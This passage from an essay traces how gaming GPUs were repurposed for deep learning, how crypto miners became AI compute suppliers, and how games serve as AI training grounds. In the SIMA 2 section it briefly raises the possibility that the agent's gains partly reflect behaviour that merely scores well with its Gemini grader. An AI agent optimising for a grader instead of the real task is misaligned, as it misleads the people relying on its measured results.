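These are secondary adaptations, and they explain much of the later growth in speed. Between 2010 and 2020, the double-precision performance that scientists use rose about 20-fold. The speed at which a single GPU could run a neural network rose 317-fold between 2012 and 2020. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second measures 32-bit operations in 2012 and much simpler 8-bit ones in 2020, and assumes that the chip can skip half of the weights because they are zero. But using less precise numbers and skipping zeros are themselves adaptations to neural networks, which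 tolerate both.

Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from the newer use of its processors. In its latest quarterly figures, data centers accounted for 93% of revenue, up from 90% a year earlier, even though revenue from everything else also grew.

Nvidia still includes graphics hardware in its designs. Its Ampere architecture of 2020, used in both gaming cards and the A100 data-center chip, has hardware for drawing triangles and for ray tracing, which simulates the paths of individual rays of light, though a data-center chip need not contain every unit in the architecture. The A100's clearest inheritance from graphics is the streaming multiprocessor, which Nvidia introduced in 2006 to run both kinds of shader and which now contains the tensor cores.

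Games now use the tensor cores too. In deep learning supersampling, a neural network runs on them to help produce each frame. The tensor cores still multiply matrices for a neural network, as Nvidia intended, so their function is unchanged even though the market is new.

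## Exaptation or predictable mathematical fit

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker attributes deep learning's use of GPUs to luck. She calls the GPU's role a "hardware fluke" and describes the training of neural networks as "an entirely unimagined use case" for it. Hooker compares the GPU to the phonograph, which Edison wanted to use to preserve the last words of dying people and to teach spelling. He was disappointed when people used it for popular music. The rival view is that graphics and neural networks need the same arithmetic, so somebody was bound to use GPUs for neural networks.

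### Neural hardware before the GPU

Researchers invented backpropagation in the 1960s, reinvented it twice, and were using it to train convolutional networks by 1989. Deep networks still took decades to win wide acceptance, which Hooker blames mainly on the CPU. A CPU exchanges numbers with memory through a single channel that large matrix multiplications quickly fill. In the early 1980s, a series of essays called *Parallel Models of Associative Memory* had already argued that neural networks would need massively parallel machines.

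Engineers built unusual machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but according to Hooker, most of those that went into operation suited logic programming, then the dominant approach to AI, and ran neural networks poorly. Hooker's examples include Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Connection Machine of 1985, whose maker went bankrupt after losing its funding from DARPA, the US military research agency. Two later designs, an analog neural network chip from 1991 and HipNet-1 from 1998, were promising but short-lived, because every revision required custom silicon and they had no consumer market to cover the cost.

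That market mattered because it spread the cost of chip design across many buyers. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a new generation of chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Even at the lower figure, a thousand laboratories would each have to pay $30,000 before manufacturing, while ten million gamers would each pay $3.

Hooker gives good evidence about the market but much weaker evidence that nobody had imagined the use. In 1998, a year before Nvidia introduced its first GPU, Christian-A. Bohn described how to run part of a Kohonen map, a neural network that groups similar inputs, on graphics hardware. A patent that the European Patent Office published as *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning* (2015) lists Bohn's paper as earlier work. Microsoft owns the patent, and its inventors, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard,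 also wrote the 2005 paper on training networks with shaders. They first applied for the patent on December 9, 2003 (its priority date), before Oh and Jung published their text detector in 2004.

The patent also states that speech and handwriting recognition had attracted little interest among people who programmed GPUs, and that the programming required was neither obvious nor intuitive. The second claim is partly self-serving, since applicants have to persuade an examiner that their invention is not obvious, but the small number of early papers supports the first. A few people had imagined this use by 2003, though nothing suggests that these included the designers of the first GPUs.

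### The same sums, with more reuse

NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* calls matrix multiplication a fundamental building block of neural networks. Graphics uses the same arithmetic to compute the lighting of pixels and the positions of triangle corners.

How well such work suits a GPU depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations done for each number moved to or from memory. If a chip can perform 50 operations in the time it takes to fetch one number, a task that needs only two operations per number leaves the arithmetic units idle 96% of the time.

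Multiplying two n-by-n matrices gives a result with n² entries. Each entry takes n multiplications and about n additions, so the whole job takes about 2n³ operations. If each number moves only once, the chip has to read two matrices and write one, which is 3n² numbers:

$$\text{arithmetic intensity}=\frac{2n^3}{3n^2}=\frac{2n}{3}$$

When n is 1,000, that is about 667 operations per number. Multiplying the same matrix by a single column takes about 2n² operations, but the chip still has to read all n² numbers in the matrix, so the intensity is about 2 however large the matrix is.

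A neural network can be at either extreme, depending on how many examples it processes together. The table gives the intensity for a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs:

| Examples processed together | Operations per number moved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 192 | 277 |
| 1,000 | 667 |

The first row corresponds to the program that Steinkraus and colleagues wrote in 2005, and the third to the one by Raina and colleagues in 2009. Researchers thus created part of the fit between networks and GPUs by changing how they trained the networks.

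Graphics has much less of this reuse. Placing 10,000 corners with one four-by-four matrix takes 320,000 operations on about 80,000 numbers, or 4 operations per number, and adding more corners does not raise this ratio. A chip designed for such work needs a lot of arithmetic capacity and fast memory, but has less need to keep numbers nearby for reuse.

In *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication* (2004), Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan found that GPU programs for multiplying matrices were less efficient than good CPU programs because the GPUs could not fetch data from their nearest caches fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. They expected the same problem in any calculation that reuses its inputs heavily. Their paper is better evidence that GPUs were still a poor fit for matrix multiplication in 2004 than it is an example of researchers repurposing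 GPUs for neural networks, which is how Hooker cites it. Nvidia improved the fit two years later with the GeForce 8's shared memory.

The Microsoft patent nevertheless contains the central argument for a predictable fit. It explains that machine learning suits a GPU because learning requires much more computation than data access, unlike search and methods that classify by looking up stored examples.

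### The academic origins of GPU computing

SC19's *2019 IEEE Seymour Cray Computer Engineering Award* (2019), the abstract of an award talk at a supercomputing conference, opens with "GPU Computing didn't just happen." Dally and Hanrahan trace GPU computing directly to government-funded academic research on parallel computing, stream processing, shading languages and programmable GPUs. Both worked in this field, so they know it well but also stand to gain credit from this account.

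By 1995, Bill Dally was at MIT studying stream processing, the approach behind the programming language Brook. According to Computer Graphics World's *The Evolution of the GPU*, his research showed that stream processing could benefit applications in wireless signals, 3D graphics, encryption, internet traffic and video. The research later influenced ATI's GPUs and the Cell processor, made by Sony, Toshiba and IBM.

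"Fluke" is a poor description of GPU computing in general, since researchers had worked for years towards chips of this kind. This history is weaker evidence that neural networks were an expected use, because they are not among the listed applications or Brook's stated goals.

A good mathematical fit is also compatible with exaptation. Radar tubes could cook food because food absorbs microwaves, as it did long before anyone built a radar. An exapted component always has to suit its new function, and the third of the four tests for exaptation requires it to do so with little change. The arithmetic shared by graphics and neural networks therefore does not settle whether this was exaptation. The second test, whether the new function was outside the builders' aim, is harder to apply because Nvidia's aims changed.

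### The four tests in 2004, 2012 and today

| Test | 2004: shaders | 2012: gaming cards with CUDA | 2026: chips built for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier function? | Yes | Yes | Only for parts inherited from graphics |
| Was the new one outside the builders' aim? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Did it work at first with little change? | Yes, but not well | Yes | Does not apply |
| Did enough users take it up? | No | Yes | Yes |

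In 2004, Oh and Jung ran a neural network on an unmodified graphics card, using shaders meant for game effects. Only a few research groups did anything similar, so the fourth test fails. Gould and Vrba's word "preaptation" describes the chip well at this point, since it could serve the new function but had hardly begun to.

AlexNet's creators used unmodified cards originally made for gaming, as Jon Peddie Research notes in *How graphics became artificial intelligence*. But by 2012 Nvidia had added features for scientific users, as Dally and Keckler describe. A GPU with CUDA had become fairly general-purpose, and running a new program on such a machine is not an exaptation.

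The second test gives clearer answers for individual parts of the 2012 card:

| Part | What Nvidia built it for | Exaptation? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic units | Running shaders | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | Supplying data to shaders | Yes |
| Memory shared by groups of threads | Non-graphics programs | No |
| CUDA | Non-graphics programs | No |

Gamers kept buying cards to play games, so the games market's function did not change. Neural-network researchers benefited from the market's effect on prices. They used a mass-produced parallel processor whose development others had already paid for.

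Today's data-center chips are adaptations. The 2025 survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* describes accelerators that multiply matrices efficiently, limit how far data has to move, and increasingly support low-precision numbers and attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate different parts of a text. According to *LENS* (2026), modern accelerators usually devote much of their area or other hardware resources to matrix-multiplication circuits. Nvidia's version of these circuits, the tensor core, had no earlier use in graphics.

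The GPU therefore passes the four tests, but only if the claim is about the right part and date. Researchers exapted the arithmetic units and fast memory of gaming cards, and this became important around 2012. CUDA was not an exaptation, because it was used for the purpose Nvidia had built it for, and tensor cores are secondary adaptations.

### Networks that suited the chip

GPUs also influenced which networks researchers kept using. If researchers abandoned networks that ran slowly on GPUs, the remaining networks would fit GPUs well even if the original match had been mediocre. Hooker calls it the hardware lottery when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

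Hooker's main recent example is the capsule network, introduced in 2017 for recognizing images. Its units are short lists of numbers called capsules, each meant to represent an object or a part of one. Capsules for a nose and a mouth would both send "votes" to a capsule for a face. The network repeatedly adjusts the weight of each vote depending on how well the votes agree. Supporters hoped the network would recognize an object from a new angle more reliably than a convolutional network.

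Paul Barham and Michael Isard's *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) describes their difficulties in running capsule networks efficiently. The networks' operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but caused trouble on GPUs and Google's TPUs. In a blog post of the same name about the paper, acolyer (2019) explains that the software for these chips relies on a small set of hand-tuned routines. The best available method was to build capsules out of those routines, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

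Hooker attributes the poor performance to chips optimized too heavily for matrix multiplication. Barham and Isard attribute more of it to software, and think better compilers could help. Both explanations fit Hooker's definition, but the difference matters because improving a compiler is much cheaper than designing a chip.

Capsule networks also had faults that different hardware would not have fixed. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested 121 versions and found that the capsules did not form the intended hierarchy of parts and wholes. In one design with 16 capsules per layer, on average only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training. The training signal faded as it passed back through the network, so many capsules stopped learning. The best capsule network they knew of classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly,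 compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers.

Slow hardware may have discouraged some attempts to repair these faults, but researchers still did a great deal of follow-up work. Capsule networks are therefore weak evidence that the hardware lottery eliminated a better idea. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

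The transformer is a more important case. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as one of a larger family of networks that pass information along the links of a graph. In a transformer, every word is linked to every other, so the calculation becomes a few large matrix multiplications. Other networks in the family usually have only a few links per point. They do less arithmetic in principle but are typically orders of magnitude slower to train on current chips. The paper concludes that transformers are graph networks currently winning the "hardware lottery", meaning that they have an advantage because they suit the available hardware.

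That comparison shows that transformers are faster, but not that a sparser network would produce better results if it could train as fast. Seol (2026) goes further in *The Giant Hippocampus* and argues that GPUs made the transformer the easiest choice rather than the principled one. Testing this claim requires a rival architecture that is no longer slowed by the hardware.

### Recurrent networks without the handicap

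Recurrent networks, which transformers displaced, provide such a test. A recurrent network processes a text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called its hidden state. It calculates each new state from the previous state and the next piece of text, so a passage of 512 pieces takes 512 steps in order. This leaves most of a GPU's processors idle. A transformer can process all 512 pieces at once during training.

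*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) removed this bottleneck. Its program starts by guessing all 512 states. It checks how far each guess is from the state the network would calculate from the previous guess, then corrects all the guesses together. The corrections also form a chain, but a simpler one that processors can shorten by combining neighboring steps into pairs, then pairs of pairs. A chain of 512 takes nine rounds, because 2⁹ is 512. Three cycles of checking and correcting were enough for the networks tested. The method was up to 665 times faster than a basic step-by-step program.

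The team at Apple then trained two older designs, the LSTM of 1997 and the GRU of 2014, with almost seven billion weights each. The team compared these models with a transformer and with Mamba2, a newer recurrent design whose simpler update rule was already easy to run in parallel. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
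| Mamba2 | 8.62 |
| Adapted LSTM | 9.16 |
| Adapted GRU | 9.19 |
| Transformer | 9.55 |

The recurrent models also did better on a task that requires keeping track of a state: determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. In tests of small single-layer models, both recurrent models reached 100% accuracy, while the transformer scored 53% and Mamba2 51%, little better than guessing.

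These results support Hooker's general point, since slow training had helped to sideline designs that could compete at this size, but they don't show that attention is inferior. The recurrent models included some layers taken from Mamba, so recurrence alone may not explain their lead over the transformer. Danieli and colleagues also had to simplify the old designs so that the corrections would take little computation. In the originals, every number in the hidden state can affect every other at the next step, whereas in the adapted versions later layers have to combine these numbers. They therefore fitted the networks to the GPU to make the comparison possible.

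*M²RNN* (2026) makes a similar trade. It gives a recurrent network a table of numbers as its hidden state instead of a list, which lets it use tensor cores even with small batches. Combined with attention layers, this design beat comparable combinations that used Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, another recent recurrent layer. The largest model had seven billion weights and used one billion at a time. But *ParaTTT* (2026), a paper on making another kind of recurrent layer parallel, notes that M²RNN still has to process text in order.

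### Linear attention and the limits of the lottery

Some alternatives failed to spread for reasons other than hardware. Ordinary attention compares every piece of a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Linear attention, proposed in 2020, replaces these comparisons with a memory of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the work. Despite this advantage, its use in commercial systems was limited. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) attributes this to linear attention being worse at picking out one exact item from a long text, which matters for tasks such as completing code.

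Newer versions are better at this, and leading models now use them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a 2.8-trillion-weight model built on a form of linear attention. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that three of every four attention layers in the model use this form, and *Empowering Hybrid Attention Models on NPUs* (2026) reports the same ratio for Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

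Moonshot's researchers had to improve both the method's quality and its fit with the hardware. *Kimi Linear*, their report on an earlier model, says that the model outperformed full attention in fair comparisons, and attributes its efficiency to an algorithm that processes the text in chunks. A new architecture therefore has to suit the available hardware, as the hardware lottery implies, but it also has to produce good results.

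Researchers are still changing the transformer to suit its chips. A transformer rescales numbers between matrix multiplications in two steps, layer normalization and softmax. These steps are a small share of the calculations, but they can delay the rest unless a chip has extra circuits for them. *LENS* proposes replacing both with steps that the network learns. Chip designers optimize for networks that already have customers. Hooker notes that a chip is economically viable only if its use lasts more than about three years, which makes an untested architecture a riskier choice than matrix multiplication.

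### Without a games market

There is little evidence about how parallel chips would have developed without gamers. Researchers would still have had reasons to build them, since the stream-processing work also had uses in communications, encryption and video. The Cell processor was not a graphics card, but Sony used it in the PlayStation 3, so revenue from games also funded it. It is therefore weak evidence that such chips could have developed without gaming.

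Researchers could also have used more CPUs, as Google did in 2012, but few laboratories could have afforded Google's 16,000 processor cores. Cireşan's group reported that a GPU was about 50 times faster than a CPU for its own networks. If the same were true for AlexNet, each training run, including failed ones, would have taken eight to ten months on two CPUs instead of five to six days on two GPUs.

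Without the games market, deep learning would probably have arrived later and in fewer places, led by large companies and governments. It is impossible to say how much later. Google eventually designed a chip for neural networks, but only after deep learning had proved commercially valuable, largely on GPUs. A company considering the same investment in 2005 would have had far less evidence that it would pay off.

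A mathematical fit can exist without anyone being able to predict when it will have effects. Hooker describes how Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get accurate enough parts. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas a century later, when they had electronics. Babbage was right about what such a machine could do, but he had no way of knowing when suitable parts would exist.

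In *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing*, Peddie (2026) writes that the GPU's path now seems remarkably logical, although each generation solved one part of the problem, often without recognizing where the work was leading. The Microsoft inventors are a partial exception, because they understood in 2003 why learning would run well on a GPU and correctly predicted in 2005 that its advantage over the CPU would grow. To predict AlexNet, however, they would also have had to foresee CUDA in 2006, the publication of ImageNet in 2009, and how much accuracy a larger network would gain from both. Their patent named speech and handwriting recognition as its applications.

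## Cryptocurrency miners that became suppliers of AI computing

Cryptocurrency miners, like gamers, bought GPUs in bulk before the AI boom. Several mining companies now supply AI developers with computing power or with buildings to house the hardware, but they did not repurpose most of their mining machines for AI.

Mining determines who may add the next batch of transactions to a cryptocurrency's public record. A miner's computer combines the batch with an arbitrary number and puts both through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a long number that looks random. If the result is below a target, the miner adds the batch and receives new coins. Otherwise the computer changes the arbitrary number and tries again. If one result in a thousand is below the target, a miner needs about a thousand tries. This is closer to guessing the combination of a lock than to completing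 complex puzzles, which is how Fortune (2022) describes it. The system is called proof of work because a winning number is evidence of the failed guesses before it.

In late 2025 the world's Bitcoin miners together made about 1.1 × 10²¹ guesses per second, according to Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue* (2025). Bitcoin adds a batch of transactions roughly every ten minutes, so each batch takes about 6.6 × 10²³ guesses.

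### Which mining chips can run a neural network

Bitcoin miners use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips wired for a single task, which in this case is computing the hash function SHA-256. SHA-256 shuffles, combines and adds whole numbers but never multiplies them, so the chip lacks the multiplication circuits needed for the weighted sums in a neural network, and software can't add them. The chip also has hardly any memory and needs only a slow connection to the outside, because it takes in a short message and very occasionally outputs a winning number. An owner who stops mining can sell the chip to another miner or scrap it.

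Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used a hash function that repeatedly looked up entries in a large table. Mining speed therefore depended mostly on memory bandwidth, which gaming cards already had, so specialized chips offered much less of an advantage. An Nvidia card used to mine Ethereum could also run a neural network without hardware changes.

But the card could not run every network. A card with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold about four billion weights at 16 bits each, and training takes several times as much memory because the card must also hold the corrections and intermediate results. The connections between cards were a worse problem. Cards in a mine work on separate guesses and exchange almost no data, so miners often attached each one through a narrow link that was too slow for training data. Coates and colleagues had needed InfiniBand to train one network across several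 machines, but mines had no use for such connections. A mine's GPUs were therefore better suited to jobs that split into independent pieces, such as rendering the frames of a film or running small trained networks, than to training a large model.

### CoreWeave and the end of Ethereum mining

CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out GPUs for AI, began in 2017 as an Ethereum miner named Atlantic Crypto. Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018, and the company took its present name the next year and started renting its GPUs to other businesses. Castle Island's notes to a podcast interview with one of the founders, *Brian Venturo (CoreWeave) on the journey from mining crypto to the cloud*, mention a fleet of 50,000 GPUs, some bought cheaply from insolvent mining farms. CoreWeave had limited the fleet to Nvidia cards with more memory. This also helped with mining, because the table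 that Ethereum miners had to keep in GPU memory was outgrowing cards with 4 gigabytes.

In September 2022 Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, which picks who adds the next batch of transactions from among people who have locked up coins as a deposit. The switch, known as the Merge, left miners with GPUs that had cost about $15 billion, by a consultancy's estimate in *The Ethereum 'Merge'*. They could mine other coins, but The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) predicted that profits on those coins would fall sharply as Ethereum's miners moved to them. About a week before the Merge, CoinDesk's *Large Ethereum Miners Look to Cloud Computing, AI Ahead of The Merge* (2022) reported that some of the largest miners were looking at cloud computing and AI.

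CoreWeave had a head start because it was already doing visual effects and machine learning work for clients before the Merge, according to Castle Island's *Brannin McBee (Core Weave) on moving from GPU mining to specialized compute*. The Block reported that mining still accounted for $9.7 million of CoreWeave's $15.8 million revenue in 2022. CoreWeave therefore had the idea of serving AI companies before the Merge removed its main alternative, mining.

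Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025) reports, from the company's share-sale filing, that revenue then rose to $228.9 million in 2023 and $1.92 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 120 times that of 2022, and little of the growth can have come from old mining cards. According to Fortune (2025), CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets by the end of 2024. That is nearly as much as all Ethereum miners together were thought to have spent on GPUs, and CoreWeave was buying new chips on a scale that no mining fleet could match. It probably still benefited from its mining experience in finding cheap power and keeping tens of thousands of GPUs busy, much as Corning brought older knowledge of glass to optical fiber.

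### What has to change in the building

Bitcoin miners have land and high-capacity power connections that they can use for AI computing, but no GPUs to convert. Both industries measure sites in megawatts, and one megawatt can run at most about a thousand AI chips.

A typical Bitcoin machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts and sits on an open shelf in a shed, cooled by large fans that blow in outside air. Nvidia's GB300 system packs 72 GPUs into a single cabinet, and they would draw 72 kilowatts even at 1,000 watts each. Wiring and floors built for mining machines can't support such a cabinet, and air can't easily remove its heat, so builders usually pipe liquid to the chips. Less dense equipment can still use air. IREN, an Australian company that started in Bitcoin mining, has a contract to supply Nvidia with 60 megawatts of air-cooled computing, according to *IREN Limited Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*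 (2026).

The electricity supply also has to become more dependable. A mine that loses power for ten minutes loses only the guesses it would have made in that time, and some mines earn money by switching off when the grid is short of power. When a training run stops, all the work since its last saved copy is lost, and thousands of expensive GPUs sit idle. AI tenants therefore want backup batteries and generators. They also want fast links between the chips and high-capacity fiber to the site, whereas a mine needs only an ordinary internet connection.

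TeraWulf, a Bitcoin miner, expects the AI buildings at its Lake Mariner campus in New York State to cost about $8.9 million per megawatt of computing equipment, according to *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026). Land and a power connection cost much less. Core Scientific, another miner, paid about $233 million for a Texas site that should support about 430 megawatts, or roughly $0.5 million per megawatt (Core Scientific, 2026). The two figures come from different states and count megawatts differently (Core Scientific's includes power for cooling), but these differences are too small to explain the gap. Converting a mine therefore mostly means building a new data center on an existing site.

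### Three Bitcoin miners in late 2026

Bitcoin miners now earn about a third of their revenue from AI, according to Daodu (*Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI*, 2026). Prism MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) lists American Bitcoin and BitFuFu as two of the few that still focus on mining. CleanSpark, a longtime miner, has just signed a $6.6 billion AI lease.

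Core Scientific, IREN and TeraWulf are further along. The table gives their results for the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, and the values of their contracts. The results come from *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026), EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026) and Griffin. The contract values come from the companies' announcements.

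| | Core Scientific | IREN | TeraWulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it mainly sells to AI companies | Space and power | Use of its own GPUs | Space and power |
| AI revenue in the quarter | $215.4 million | $200 million | $63 million |
| Share of total revenue | 92% | 88% | 83% |
| AI capacity | 485 MW earning rent | 480 MW, originally planned for the end of 2026 | 102 MW earning rent |
| Signed business | Over $24 billion | $20.3 billion | $19 billion with Anthropic, $6.7 billion with Fluidstack, $1.1 billion with Core42 |

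These changes are recent. A year earlier, AI brought in only 18% of Core Scientific's revenue, and TeraWulf (2025) was running 245 megawatts of mining capacity at Lake Mariner and 22.5 megawatts for AI. Core Scientific freed some of its power by switching off mining machines, and its chief executive expects the company to finish leaving Bitcoin by the end of December. IREN's mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million in a single quarter, according to Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* (2026).

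The contract totals are hard to compare because the contracts last from five to twenty years and cover different things. Core Scientific's agreements with the chip company AMD cover about 530 megawatts for 15 years and could bring in more than $14 billion, according to Core Scientific (2026). That is about $1.8 million per megawatt per year. IREN's five-year contract with Nvidia, at $3.54 billion for 60 megawatts, comes to $11.8 million per megawatt per year. IREN gets over six times as much because it supplies the GPUs, but it also has to buy them and bears the risk that they lose value quickly.

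Nobody seems to have published a sound estimate of how much of the world's AI capacity comes from former miners. Daodu's figure of one third is a share of miners' revenue, not of AI capacity. Core Scientific and TeraWulf together collect rent on 587 megawatts, so the amount is not trivial, but adding up companies' announcements would give far too high a total. Many of the announced megawatts don't exist yet, and some would be counted twice because CoreWeave, also a former miner, rents all 485 of Core Scientific's rented megawatts.

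### Debt, tenants and delays

That lease is also Core Scientific's most obvious weakness. The company has about $4.3 billion of long-term debt and only one AI tenant. CoreWeave also depends on a few customers, two of which supplied 77% of its revenue in 2024, and its shares fell by almost half in the month before Ehsan wrote. Core Scientific is adding AMD as a tenant to reduce its dependence on CoreWeave, but AMD's leases don't start until 2027. Until then, trouble at one of CoreWeave's main customers could make it harder for CoreWeave to pay its rent, and in turn for Core Scientific to repay its lenders.

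TeraWulf has dealt with the same worry by finding a guarantor, Google. If Anthropic defaults on its 20-year lease at a new campus in Kentucky, Google must either take over the lease or make a payment that reduces the debt. This protection begins only when the lease does, so it does not protect lenders if construction runs late. TeraWulf has hired the engineering firm Fluor under a contract with cost and schedule protections, but they have not yet agreed on the guaranteed maximum price.

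TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus is slightly behind schedule. In the summer, the company expected the first hall of its next building to start earning rent in late September, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*. In early November it still expected this "shortly". Its cost estimate rose from $8.6 million per megawatt to $9.1 million, then fell to $8.9 million, staying within the range it first gave. TeraWulf expects the finished campus to earn about $700 million a year in rent, on roughly $3.9 billion of construction. At that rate, rent would cover the construction cost in about five and a half years, before interest and running costs.

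IREN's plans are the most stretched. It wants AI contracts running at more than $4 billion a year by January 31, 2027. Its latest quarter, multiplied by four, comes to $800 million, so it needs a fivefold increase in four months. IREN has already moved the deadline from the end of 2026 and warns that it could slip again, to the end of February, because of supply timing and a design change requested by a customer. The company says signed contracts and funding cover the target. Customers do fund part of the investment. In an earlier deal for 76,000 GPUs, Microsoft agreed to pay 20% in advance, about a third of what IREN had to invest, according to *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. But IREN still plans to spend $15 billion in the financial year ending in June 2027, and $6 billion of that depends partly on market conditions.

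### Reusing a grid connection

The four tests for exaptation give a different result for each thing a miner owns:

| Test | Ethereum GPUs | Bitcoin ASICs | Mine buildings | Grid connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an earlier function? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the same one |
| Was the new one outside the builders' aim? | No | No new one | Usually | No |
| Did it work at first with little change? | For small jobs | No | Rarely | Yes |
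| Did enough users take it up? | Yes, for a time | No | Mostly after rebuilding | Yes |

The miners' GPUs are not a case of exaptation, because Nvidia was already selling its chips for AI when miners bought them. Miners who switched their cards to neural networks were using them in a way that Nvidia had planned for, even if the miners had not.

AI companies most want a mine's grid connection, because a company that already has one can skip much of the wait for new power. Under TeraWulf's plans for Muskie, another Kentucky site, the first 500 megawatts should begin to arrive in 2028. The next 500 need new generation, and the gas plant that the local utility proposes is not due until 2031, although TeraWulf hopes to get some of the power sooner.

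AI companies' use of miners' power connections is the ordinary redeployment of a general resource, because the connections still deliver electricity to computers. It could also be called speciation, in Levinthal's sense, if the emphasis is on the new buyers and their stricter demands. One could argue for exaptation under Mokyr's definition, because miners chose their sites for one trait, cheap electricity, and AI companies, which can pay more for power, value them for another, immediate availability. But availability is not a function of the connection. In a shortage, any pump or truck already in stock becomes more valuable without acquiring a new function.

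CoreWeave's experience with GPUs fits the definition of exaptation better than any of the equipment does. The founders gained that experience by mining Ethereum, and it proved useful for a business they had not planned to build. Nobody has yet compared former miners with their rivals in AI computing, as Cattani did with fiber-optics companies.

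## Video games as training grounds and data for AI

Gamers' spending helped fund the chips used to train AlexNet, and AI developers also use the games themselves. They let programs practice inside a game, take labeled images from its graphics, train models on recordings of people playing it, or train a model to generate a playable world. One project often combines several of these uses.

### Learning from the score

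In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Arcade games suit this method well. The score serves as the reward, so nobody has to judge each attempt. The program can restart from the same position as often as necessary, and losing a life damages no equipment, whereas a robot that falls may need repairs. A computer can also run many copies of a game at once, faster than any person could play.

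In 2013 Bellemare and colleagues turned a collection of Atari games into a standard test for game-playing programs, the Arcade Learning Environment. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), it led to breakthroughs in deep reinforcement learning. Also in 2013, DeepMind, then a small London company, introduced an agent that learned to play seven of the games from only the screen's pixels and the score. For each possible move, a convolutional network estimated how many more points the agent could expect to collect.

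Suppose the network estimates that moving left is worth 5 points. The program moves left, scores 1 point, and now puts its best next move at 6 points. Later points count for a little less, say 90% of their value, so moving left seems to have been worth more than 5:

1 + (0.9 × 6) = 6.4

Training shifts the first estimate from 5 towards 6.4. After millions of such corrections, the program can play by choosing the move with the highest estimate. DeepMind's agent beat earlier programs on six of the seven games and an expert human player on three. But it needed a separately trained network for each game, and early agents of this kind largely failed outside the settings where they had trained.

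### An agent for many games

SIMA 2 is a more general agent that follows written instructions in many 3D games. It works from the screen image and uses keyboard and mouse controls, as a human player does. Google DeepMind built it from a small version of its Gemini model and trained it on three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim*. The agent first learned to imitate recorded human play, then improved through reinforcement learning.

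Most of these games have no score that records whether a player has, for example, gathered wood. Google DeepMind therefore had to add the reward and reset that an arcade game already provides, so it built its own tasks, each with a saved starting point, an instruction and an automatic check. In commercial games, the checks used for testing often detect the text that appears on the screen when a player picks something up.

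In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. It also beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each of two games it had not trained on, the Viking survival game *ASKA* and *Minecraft*. In *Minecraft*, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories. People new to the games also found the tests hard, succeeding on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of the *ASKA* tasks and 19% of the *Minecraft* ones.

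SIMA 2 then practiced *ASKA* without human demonstrations. It attempted a fixed set of tasks, and a Gemini model graded video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or higher counting as success. The team trained the agent on these graded attempts and repeated the process. SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of the tasks at first but eventually passed all of them, with a higher average grade than people who had played for several hours or more.

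Gemini graded the final results as well as the practice, so some of the improvement may come from behavior that happens to score well with Gemini. In a second experiment, which provides a better check, Gemini also chose the practice tasks, and team members then told the trained agent what to do as it worked through *ASKA*'s sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

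### Street scenes from Grand Theft Auto V

A self-driving car must distinguish road, pavement and pedestrians in camera images. Researchers train networks to do this on photographs in which people have labeled every pixel. Labeling takes 60 minutes per image for the CamVid dataset and 90 for Cityscapes. Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016), in *Playing for Data*, got such labels much faster by using images from *Grand Theft Auto V*, a crime game set in a detailed imitation of Los Angeles.

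The researchers had no access to the game's code, so they placed a small program between the game and the graphics card to record the drawing commands. To draw a surface, a game sends the card a shape, a texture and a shader. Pixels that share all three almost always belong to the same type of object. The researchers' software used these combinations to divide each image into patches, and a person clicked on a patch to give it a label such as "car". The software then applied that label to every patch with the same combination in the other images. It also learned rules, such as that a certain shape always belongs to a car.

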